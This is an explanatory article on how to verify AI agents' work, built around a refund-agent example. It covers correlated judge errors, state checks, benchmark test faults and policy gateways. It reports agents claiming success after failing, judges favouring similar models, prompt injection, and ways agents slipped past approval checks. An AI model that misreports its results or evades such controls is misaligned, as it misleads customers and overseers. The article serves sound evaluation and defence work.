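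The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, including one in which judges chose the better of two answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

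Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Using only the best judge from each developer didn't help either, and reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Kohli also tested whether the judges were only failing on the pairs that people found hard. He shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. The judges therefore seem to share difficulties that people do not, so a shop's staff can't predict which cases the judges will miss from which cases they find hard themselves.

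The results depend partly on what counts as an error. People often disagreed about these sentences, and the judges called too many pairs contradictory, so the judges may have made some shared errors because they understood the labels differently than people did. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli tested classification and choices between two answers, and judges' errors may be correlated differently when they read long agent transcripts.

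### Judges that favour their own kind

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own output higher than the output deserves. It is hard to detect because the judge's output may really be better, in which case a higher score is correct. Suppose a judge assesses 100 attempts by each of two refund agents, one built on the judge's model and one on another. The shop knows from its payment and identity records which attempts were sound.

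| | Agent on the judge's model | Agent on another model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound attempts | 80 | 70 |
| Sound attempts the judge passed | 78 | 68 |
| Faulty attempts the judge passed | 10 of 20 | 6 of 30 |
| Total passes | 88 | 74 |

The judge scores the agent built on its own model 14 points higher than the other agent. Ten of those points reflect better work, and the other four arise because the judge passed half of that agent's faults but only a fifth of the other's. The judge may be biased, or one agent's faults may be subtler than the other's, so the shop should compare similar faults or have people assess the same attempts.

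Goel and colleagues used a statistical version of this comparison to test whether judges also favour models that merely resemble them. Nine judges marked written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, gave a smaller model from its own family 71% and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

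All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, so similarity accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation that accuracy left unexplained. The accuracy figures came from the multiple-choice version, so they may have missed some differences in the quality of the written answers.

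A judge can show self-preference without recognising its own writing. Without an answer key, it has to compare each answer with the one it would give, so a model that gives similar answers will score well even when both are wrong. This also penalises models that are more accurate than the judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, the results overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Replacing a judge with another model from the same family is therefore a poor way to correct self-preference.

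### One false reply and all its readers

The problems so far arise even when the evidence is accurate. When judges share inaccurate evidence, it can mislead them all, even if they have no weakness in common. For example, if the payment service rejects the €80 refund but a faulty program between the service and the agent replies "success", every judge that relies on that reply can wrongly conclude that the refund went through.

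1. The agent reads the reply and tells the customer that her money is on its way.
2. The transcript records the tool call, the reply and the message. Nobody has altered it, and every line is accurate, because the tool did reply "success".
3. A judge model finds an identity check, one refund and the right amount, and passes the attempt.
4. Another company's judge reads the same transcript and also passes it.

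Neither judge has reasoned badly. The payment service's own ledger shows no refund, but nobody gave it to them.

In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, a false record has θ = 1 because every reader misses it. Suppose that 20% of faulty attempts have a transcript that looks perfect because the record is false, and that each judge independently misses 10% of the other faults. One judge passes 28% of the faulty attempts, two judges together pass 20.8%, and nine still pass 20%. Two judges and a reliable check of the ledger would pass at most 0.8%.

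Agents do accept false replies. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on seven websites that the researchers could alter. In one kind of alteration, the website returned a success message but left its data unchanged. The agents could have discovered this by rechecking the data, but they failed in 70% of the 504 runs with this alteration. The same agents also failed about 44% of all tasks on the unaltered websites, so the false replies did not cause every failure.

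Across all types of alteration, 75% of failures ended with the agent declaring the task finished while a required change was missing. Yin and colleagues detected the missing changes by scoring each run from the website's stored data. They didn't test judge models, but a judge that read only the transcript would have seen the same success message the agent saw.

### Twenty-four altered files

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tested models that judged evidence about computer networks. Each agent could change only one router, so nobody could tell from a single agent's report whether the whole network worked. A program therefore collected readings from all the relevant routers into a dossier, and a verifier model decided whether the dossier supported the claim that the job was complete.

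The researchers started with six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each. One version contained an outdated reading, another attributed a reading to the wrong command, a third contained a reading that a later one contradicted, and the fourth presented a summary as a router's raw output. Two verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every dossier three times. Both accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones all three times. A rule-based program accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones.

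The rule checker's perfect score is little evidence of how well rules work in general. Zhang and colleagues wrote its rules for exactly the four defects they had planted, an advantage the verifiers did not have, and they acknowledge that it would not recognise other defects. The 24 altered dossiers came from only six tasks. Both verifiers came from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show how a more varied pair would have done.

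The result for the verifiers is still worrying because they did not act on defects that were visible in the text, whereas the judges in the refund example had no way to know that the reply was false. The two models therefore shared a weakness as well as the same evidence. A verifier that accepts everything adds no information, and adding more verifiers like it would not help.

In another experiment in the paper, Zhang and colleagues prepared 27 dossiers that looked satisfactory but contained readings from the wrong router, substituted records or readings taken before a fault. An evaluator that looked only at the content accepted all 27, while a program that checked each reading's source and time rejected them all. Adding a verifier model to that program changed none of its decisions.

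### When success is out of the judge's sight

A capable judge may also fail because it lacks the evidence it needs. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent repeatedly edited a website's signup pages to get more simulated visitors to sign up. After each edit, an evaluator decided whether to keep the change. The agent reported every edit as an improvement, but 56% of the edits reduced signups or left them unchanged.

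Park and Choi used a stronger model than the agent as the evaluator. It had access to the full pages, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not to the number of signups. They instructed it to demand evidence and to be wary of decorative edits. It still accepted many harmful changes, and 44% of those it accepted had harmed signups. It also rejected about 38% of the real improvements, so making it stricter would not have solved the problem. In one case it approved a new headline section as a clean improvement, and signups fell by 23.

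The same judge made no false acceptances on another task, where success meant meeting five requirements it could check by reading the pages, such as having exactly three signup steps. On the signup task, it could see that a page had grown longer but not how visitors would respond. An evaluator that read the signup count accepted no harmful changes, but this was true by definition because it kept a change only if signups rose.

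This was a pilot with three runs of six edits for each kind of evaluator, and the researchers chose how the simulated visitors would respond. A different simulation could produce a larger or smaller gap. The signup count was also an imperfect measure of success. Signups rose when the agent removed email verification, but the judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts, and a real business might agree with that decision.

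### Two calculations with one definition

A shared definition can do as much damage as a shared record. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two public catalogues of satellites and other objects in space. The project counted how many objects the catalogues disagreed on as to whether they were still in orbit. To guard against mistakes, it calculated this and six other figures twice, once with a program that worked from the original files and once with a separate set of database queries that worked from a converted copy.

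The two methods agreed on all seven figures, but three of the figures were wrong. The worst error was in the number of disagreements between the two catalogues, which both methods put at 932 and a later check put at 220. Both methods used the same list of status codes and counted an object as still in orbit unless the list marked its code as gone. For example, one catalogue's entry for the Gemini 8 spacecraft ended when it docked with another vehicle, while the other catalogue recorded its landing. Both entries were correct, but the project counted them as a disagreement. The matching results showed only that both methods had applied the same definition correctly.

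Rovai then asked three Claude models, 75 times in total, to write another program to check this figure. Some requests required an independent method, some prohibited any sharing of code, and some included the catalogue's own definitions of its status codes. In 72 of the 75 attempts, the new program also returned 932. Even when the definitions were included, 29 of 30 programs did. Only one of the 75 programs would have exposed the problem, because it stopped and listed the unclassified codes.

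The models worked from the faulty program and couldn't look anything up, so an agent that could fetch its own sources might do better. All three models also came from one developer, and this was a single task. The project's staff read the catalogue's documentation and corrected the figure to 261, which was also wrong. They reached 220 only by checking each object's later history, in a file that neither calculation had used.

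### Instructions planted in shared material

The agent and the judge may also both read text written to influence any model that reads it, such as a passage in a web page or a customer's message. This technique is known as prompt injection, and a single passage may affect both the work and the verdict on it. Adding more judges that read the same passage may not solve the problem, because similarly trained models may respond to it in similar ways.

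A judge can't avoid all untrusted text, because it may need to read the customer's message to decide whether the agent's answer was relevant. But checking whether a payment took place doesn't require the message, so the shop can use an ordinary program for that.

### Making the second check worth having

Choosing a model from a different developer is a sensible start, but the benefit is small. In Kohli's main experiment, the average correlation was 0.44 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. Sion and April used a verifier from another provider, and it caught no more faults than the builder's own tests.

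Two products with different names may run on the same model, because a company can build its product on another company's model. Developers that have no connection may still train on much of the same public text. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one sold by Google and one by Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

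Separate evidence usually helps more than a different model, because it can expose faults that the transcript doesn't show. For the refund, a program can read the payment ledger while a judge model reads the conversation. Separate evidence can help even if every reader uses the same model. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system in which one Claude model drafts a document and another compares it with the sources. The checking model judged that 52% of the drafts it reviewed contained fabricated material. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of those verdicts were right, but a checker without the sources could not have made the comparison.

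A second judge can catch faults that the first misses even when their errors are correlated. If each judge misses a share p of the faults and their errors have correlation r, the share missed by both is p² + r × p × (1 − p). The table shows this share for judges that each miss 10%. If either judge can block a release, only the faults that both miss get through.

| Correlation between the judges' misses | Faults that both miss | Share of one judge's misses that the other catches |
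|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 68% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At the average correlation in Kohli's panel, the extra judge would still catch over half of what the other missed. It would also raise more false alarms, since either judge can block sound work. Kohli's panel gained less because it took a majority vote, which let weaker judges outvote the best one. Its 72.0% accuracy was still about 4.5 points above the average judge's, which is useful to a team that doesn't know which judge is best. The majority was right 91% of the time when the judges were unanimous and 63% when they were not, so a team could send the divided cases to a person.

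The shop can measure how often its judges fail together by testing them on attempts whose faults are already known from people or separate records. It runs each judge separately, with the material it would have in normal use, and counts the faults that both miss. Suppose each of two judges misses 20 of 200 known faults. If their misses were independent, they would be expected to share about two. If they share seven, the joint miss rate is 3.5%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 7%. The shop can also choose a judge by testing several candidates on the 20 faults that its current judge missed.

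The set should include false tool replies and outdated records as well as errors in the agent's reasoning. Otherwise the shop will measure only shared weaknesses and conclude that its judges are safer than they are. The shop should also repeat the measurement when a developer updates either model, since an update can change which faults the two share.

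## Deterministic tests and checks of tool state

An ordinary program can catch many of the faults that judge models all miss. For example, it can compare the amount in the payment records with €80. This check is a deterministic test, meaning it always returns the same verdict on the same evidence.

Deterministic tests suit exact values, like the amount of a refund, and formats, like the number of digits in an order number. They can also establish how a program behaves on particular inputs. If the shop runs its refund procedure on requests made 14 and 15 days after delivery, it learns for certain what happens on those two days, but nothing about an order that arrived in two parcels. Anthropic lists speed, low cost and easy debugging among the strengths of these tests. One weakness it lists is that they reject valid work in a form the test's author didn't expect.

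A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. A test that looks for "€80.00" in the agent's message will always fail an agent that writes "80 euros", so rerunning the test won't expose the mistake. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks for agents that use tools. They disagreed with 51 of 312 verdicts (16%) in the two benchmarks that grade mainly by rules, and with 41 of 184 (22%) in the two that use judge models. The benchmarks set different tasks, so these rates allow only a rough comparison between the two grading methods.

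### A state check on the refund

A tool-state check compares what changed in a database, file or service with what should have changed. The shop can check the refund this way in six steps.

1. Before the run, list the changes that the task requires and those that it permits. Every other change is forbidden.
2. Load a fresh copy of the shop's databases and save a snapshot.
3. Run the agent until it stops, and let any queued jobs finish.
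4. Take a second snapshot through a read-only account whose password the agent does not hold.
5. List every row that someone added, deleted or altered between the two snapshots.
6. Pass the attempt only if every required change is on the list and no forbidden change is.

The separate account in step 4 keeps the agent from influencing what the grader reads. The grader should also read the database directly instead of relying on the refund tool's replies, which can be false.

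Suppose the customer's order is number 5107. The table compares a correct agent with one that only claims to have paid, and with one that first mistakenly marks order 5170 as refunded and never corrects it.

| Change | Status | Correct agent | Agent that only claims a refund | Agent that also alters another order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check passed for this customer | Required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
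| One refund of €80 on order 5107 | Required | Yes | No | Yes |
| Message sent to this customer | Required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff note added to order 5107 | Permitted | Yes | No | No |
| Order 5170 marked as refunded | Forbidden | No | No | Yes |
| **Verdict** | | **Pass** | **Fail** | **Fail** |

All three agents may have sent the customer the same message, "Your refund has been issued". The check requires a message but doesn't use its wording as evidence. The shop also didn't have to foresee a mix-up with order 5170, because it forbids everything not on its list.

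For comparisons like the one in step 5, *Agent-Diff* (2026) matches rows by primary key, the permanent identifier of each row. A key that appears only in the second snapshot marks an inserted row, one that appears only in the first marks a deleted row, and one that appears in both marks an updated row if the row's contents differ. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that five copies of a test system, given identical actions, differed only in their timestamps, so its grader ignores timestamp columns. It also warns against identifying a permitted row by a value that the task changes. For example, a rule that permits changes to "delivered orders" stops matching order 5107 once its status becomes "refunded", and the grader then wrongly reports damage.

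Counting changes is not enough, because two imports of 200 customers have identical counts even if one gets a customer's name wrong, as *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) points out. The paper also describes a hidden trigger (a rule that makes the database change one table whenever another changes) that alters an unrelated table, although the submitted command looks the same as before. The snapshots therefore have to cover every table, including those the agent's commands never mention. Writing the same value twice leaves no difference between snapshots, so *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) detects repeated actions with counters that increase with every write.

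The shop should test the check before relying on it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports deliberately damaging each type of database in the study and confirming that the comparison detected the damage. The shop can run a script that pays twice, one that refunds the wrong order and one that does nothing, and confirm that each fails the check.

### How AppWorld and τ-bench check outcomes

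AppWorld is a benchmark of 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. The agent writes code to operate the apps. According to *ProST* (2025), the grader tests the final database against several hand-written assertions, all of which must hold. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) notes in a comparison of benchmarks that these assertions cover unintended changes as well as completion of the task.

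*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) takes a stricter approach. The agent serves a customer, played by a language model, at a shop or an airline. When the conversation ends, the database must exactly match the one expected outcome, and the agent's replies must contain any required text. In one task, a customer returns a water bottle and asks how much each of two options would save her. The agent passes if the return is the only change to the database and its replies include "54.04" and "41.64".

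Comparing the whole database catches every stray change without a list of permitted changes, but it works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore specified details such as the customer's preferred payment method, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. Some errors remained, and *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, repaired 6 of 50 airline tasks and 12 of 114 shop tasks.

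They repaired none of the 114 tasks in telecom, a third domain that *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had added. A program builds each telecom task from functions that break something on a simulated phone, functions that repair it and functions that test whether the service works. It confirms that the tests pass only after all the repairs. This probably helps explain the lack of errors, since nobody has to work out the expected outcome by hand.

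The simulated customer is another source of wrong verdicts. Barres and colleagues found that it made critical errors in 12% of shop conversations and 6% of telecom ones. A grader that checks only the database can fail the agent for the simulated customer's error.

Both kinds of check need special care when the right outcome is no change, for example because the policy forbids a refund. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks. GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks in Yao and colleagues' own tests. The refund shop should require evidence that the agent handled a refusal properly, such as a recorded reason, and publish the do-nothing agent's score beside those of the agents it evaluates.

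### Agents that report success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses AppWorld and τ²-Bench to measure how often a failing agent reports success, which Advani calls false success. The AppWorld agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finished, so Advani did not have to interpret their language. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with such a report (75.8%), the agent claimed success.

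By the study's counts, about 71% of these agents' 2,014 reports of success were false, while all 454 of their reports of failure were true.

Advani's 75.8% figure excludes runs that stopped without a report, as well as two agent designs that reported success every time they finished. The remaining agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all far behind current models.

The τ²-Bench data cover eight newer model families. Advani sorted 1,730 failed runs in these data by searching the agent's final message for set phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot".

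| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The paper also gives the airline and shop range as 44–52% in its introduction and 45–48% in its abstract, but the gap with telecom is large on any of these figures. A likely reason is that the customer can check the result in telecom, while only the agent can look at the records in the other two domains. If the agent says the phone works but it has no signal, the customer can object before the conversation ends.

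Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because the comparison rests on one telecom domain with 15 false successes. The phrases may also have missed some cases, since several refer to refunds, bookings and cancellations, which come up less often when someone is repairing a phone. But the idea is easy to apply. The payment service can send the customer its own confirmation, so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's message.

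Rates also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

### How judge models did on the same runs

Advani then asked five judge models whether the agents in a sample of τ²-Bench runs had completed their tasks. He scored each judge by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

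Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result, 0.64, when it could not read the agent's final message. It scored 0.58 with the message and 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of completion. Among agents that had failed, they rated those that admitted it as more likely to have failed than those that claimed success, so a shop that used such a judge to choose its agent would favour one that misleads customers.

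A simple program that had learned which words and word pairs accompany false success did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Staff who reviewed the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% if they used the best judge's ratings. However, half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse. The program can help staff decide which conversations to check first, but comparing each promised refund with the payment ledger would be more reliable.

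Advani also presents the judges' best score on AppWorld, 0.54, as a failure of judgment, but this result is much weaker evidence. All 200 runs in that test had failed, and the judges had to separate the agents that admitted failure from those that did not, using only the sequence of calls. They were asked, however, whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

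### Tests that reject correct work

State checks and software tests can both be wrong, because a person has to specify the right answer. To catch such errors, three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

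In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem was to make a diagram tool read type labels in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

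OpenAI examined only problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500. Faults like these also favor models that have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the model recalled in its reasoning from the software's release notes.

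OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of them as broken, while engineers working in groups of five confirmed 249. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

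### Tests that accept wrong work

The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks are broken, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 percentage points, so a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what an unfair test required, or its work may have been incomplete and the test too weak to detect this. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Weak tests also accounted for most of the successful attacks on SplitBench.

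State checks can fail correct runs and pass incorrect ones. Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed 112 runs on τ²-Bench and found that the grader had wrongly failed eight and wrongly passed three. In one wrongly failed run, a customer was cancelling two reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled trips. In one wrongly passed run, the agent transferred a customer to a person without returning the two orders she wanted to return, and the grader accepted the unchanged database.

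Experts can also disagree about whether a test's verdict is wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the agent's solution better for the customer, but an airline might agree with the failing verdict.

When the shop decides whether to release an agent, wrong passes do more damage than wrong failures. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If a checker fails 20% of sound agents and passes 5% of faulty ones, a pass raises the chance that the agent is sound to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. A checker that fails 5% of sound agents and passes 20% of faulty ones is wrong just as often, but a pass from it raises the chance only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%.

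Reviewers are nevertheless more likely to look for wrong failures than for wrong passes. OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified problems for review because a model kept failing them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses two models to separate agents' mistakes from faults in τ-bench, and it also starts from failed runs. The shop should have people review a random sample of passes too.

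A grader can avoid many disputes by checking only the facts that matter. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark that does this, and its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 runs. In the other 19, it failed runs that the experts had passed. This is encouraging, but the team was testing its own benchmark, and the tasks differed from those in the four audited benchmarks.

### When nobody stated the criterion

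A precise test can conflict with an ordinary instruction. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, control simulated robots. The agent received an instruction, such as to open a drawer, but could not see the rule that decided success. In 14 attempts it pulled the drawer out by 62 to 136 millimetres and stopped, but the rule required more than 140 millimetres.

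Chu and colleagues analysed 413 failures, of which 79 involved a criterion missing from the instruction and 19 involved one that contradicted it, or 24% in total. The share was 57% on the LIBERO-PRO benchmark and 13% on RoboCasa365. They were classifying their own system's failures, so they had some reason to blame the benchmarks, but the drawer measurements are hard to dispute.

An evaluator can publish the standard for success and still keep the expected answers secret. For example, telling an agent to "open the drawer by at least 14 centimetres" defines success without helping the agent cheat.

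### What an end state leaves out

A check of the end state can miss faults in how the agent reached it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could return a customer's order without the confirmation that the policy requires and still pass τ-bench. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), such a check also overlooks efficiency and the quality of the conversation. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found breaches of procedure in 27–78% of passing τ-bench runs. Their method relied partly on judge models, so the exact range is uncertain.

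The refund check can require an identity check only because the identity service saves a record of each one. Even with these records, the two snapshots show that an identity check and a refund both took place, but not which came first. To show the order, the shop needs a sequence number or a trustworthy time on each record. It can't use timestamps for this if its grader discards them as noise.

Some actions leave no trace in a snapshot. If the agent marks order 5170 as refunded and then reverses the change, the two snapshots match, although the other customer may already have received an email about the refund. An agent that reads a stranger's address changes nothing in the database, so the shop would need a log of what the agent read.

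Harm can also appear after the second snapshot. An agent might shorten how long a database keeps old orders, and the database would delete them a week later. The study *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* therefore compared settings and permissions as well as data, and recorded delayed damage separately. Its main measure counted only losses that remained after an attempt to recover the data. This captures lasting harm but leaves out damage that someone spent a night repairing. To find delayed damage, the shop can move the system's clock forward a month in a test copy and take a third snapshot.

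Effects outside the shop's own systems are harder to check. During a test, a stand-in for the bank can record each payment request without moving any money. But if it accepts every request, the test will not show that the real bank rejects refunds to closed accounts. To find these failures, the shop would have to compare its live refunds with its bank statements some days later.

A physical effect may leave no record to read. If the agent also arranges for a courier to collect a faulty kettle, somebody has to confirm that the kettle left the house. A photograph may help, but programs that interpret images make many mistakes. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that the best of 13 such programs reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 when judging whether a robot had succeeded at a task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share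 of failures that the program recognises, and guessing scores 0.5.

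## Policy controls on what the agent may do

A policy control is a rule that a program outside the model applies to each action before it happens. The program then allows the action, refuses it or escalates it to a person. A policy control can therefore stop a wrong refund before the agent pays it, whereas a test such as a state check can only reveal the refund afterward and doesn't reverse it. But a policy control can't show that an agent did its job, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rule about refunds.

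Companies usually put their policy in the prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" prompts, because they guide a model without forcing it to comply. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a prompt that told three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation. The models decided five times whether to run each of 150 commands, and let through 78% of the dangerous operations. That figure includes cases where a model asked for confirmation, on the assumption that an unattended agent would approve its own request, so it would be lower if an attentive person reviewed the requests. The models were also inconsistent, making the same decision all five times for only 49–71% of the commands, depending on the model.

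An agent's tools may not stop it from breaching policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline tasks in τ²-Bench, where the cancellation tool accepts any well-formed request, even for a booking that the policy forbids cancelling. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

### Three requirements from 1972

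*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the classical account of a component that enforces policy. The study was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It describes a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what the user may do. The component that does this checking has to meet three requirements.

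- Nobody can tamper with it. Otherwise its decisions are worthless.
- It checks every attempt. If some program escapes the check, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works.

Anderson's example of failure was a commercial operating system that suspended its memory checks while its supervisor program worked on a user's behalf. The supervisor and its supporting software contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. By comparison, Jing's system for controlling agents has 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules.

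For the refund shop, the component is a gateway between the agent and the payment service. The agent must not hold the payment service's password, or it could pay without going through the gateway. It also must not have write access to the gateway's code or rules. Anderson's scheme assumes that users are reliably identified. The shop's gateway makes the same assumption, so an impostor who passes the identity check will get the refund.

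### One refund through the gateway

Suppose the agent requests an €80 refund on order 5107. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FORGE that handles a call in roughly the following order. The shop details are not from the paper, and the option to escalate comes from Jing's design.

1. The gateway intercepts the call before it reaches the payment service.
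2. It identifies the caller from credentials supplied by the surrounding software, which show which agent is calling, in which conversation and on whose authority.
3. It collects the facts that the rules need. These include the tool, the order number, the amount, and earlier messages, tool replies and approvals that could have influenced the call.
4. It compares the facts with the rules. A rule that forbids the call overrides one that allows it, and a default applies if no rule does either.
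5. It passes an allowed call to the payment service. It returns a refused call to the agent with a reason, so that the agent can correct its mistake. An escalated call waits for a person, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. It records the request, the decision and the rule behind it in a log that the agent cannot write to.

The checking adds little delay. FORGE's median decision on τ²-Bench took less than a millisecond.

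If a member of staff approves €80 on order 5107, the agent must not be able to raise the amount to €800 or use the approval twice. Jing's early versions allowed both kinds of misuse. One checked only the description of an approved action, so an agent could replace the file that was about to run, and two of seven such replacements deleted a decoy file. Another accepted an approval that had already been used. The corrected system compares the file's hash with the approved hash and accepts each approval only once.

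The log can fail too. When eight processes wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 31% of the records disappeared. Making the processes take turns stopped the loss. An evaluator who counts refusals would mistake a missing refusal record for good behaviour.

### The identity check as a rule

In plain pseudocode, the shop's rule could look like this.

```
when the agent requests refund(order, amount):
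    customer = owner of the order, from the order database
    check    = identity check for that customer in this conversation,
               from the identity service's records

    if there is no check, or the customer failed it:
        refuse, with the reason "check the customer's identity first"
    else if amount is over €500:
        escalate to a member of staff
    else:
        allow

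    record the request and the decision
```

This rule uses the identity service's records, so nothing the agent writes can satisfy it. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) likewise accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. The rule also requires the check to happen "in this conversation", because a check from last week doesn't show who is writing today.

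The next table compares three runs in which the customer really is the account holder. The shop can observe such runs in a test by having the gateway record its decisions without enforcing them.

| | Check first | Check skipped | Check after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service confirms the customer | Before the refund | Never | After the refund |
| Refunds on order 5107 | One, of €80 | One, of €80 | One, of €80 |
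| Test of the order and payment records | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Test that also requires an identity record | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Rule's decision when the agent requests the refund | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

In all three runs, the right person receives the right amount. In the second and third, this is luck, because the agent would also have paid an impostor.

### Refused attempts as evidence

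An evaluator can find faults in an agent from a policy control's refusals, even when the control prevents all harm. For example, an agent that tries to pay without an identity check on 30 of 200 test requests has a fault, even if the gateway refuses all those payments and the agent then completes the work correctly.

Reddy and colleagues put four simple rules, which they call gates, in front of the airline tools. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the gates refused at least one call in 43 of 250 runs. The researchers take this as direct evidence that the model still attempts forbidden changes, but some of the refusals may have been false alarms. When they audited the gates on GPT-4o mini, one gate was right every time it refused a call, and another was right in only 5% of its refusals. The shop should therefore check a sample of refusals before counting them against the agent.

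The gates also raised the agents' scores, because a refusal kept the database intact and let the agent try something else. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the experiment found almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that experiment. A score obtained with a gateway measures the agent and the gateway together, so it does not apply to the agent without one.

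Reports should separate attempted breaches from completed ones. Palumbo and colleagues did so on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in tool replies. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful if the agent merely attempts the forbidden call. By that count, 0.9% of attacks succeeded against one set of FORGE's rules. The rate fell to 0.2% when Palumbo and colleagues excluded attacks that FORGE had fully blocked.

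### When a breach cancels a success

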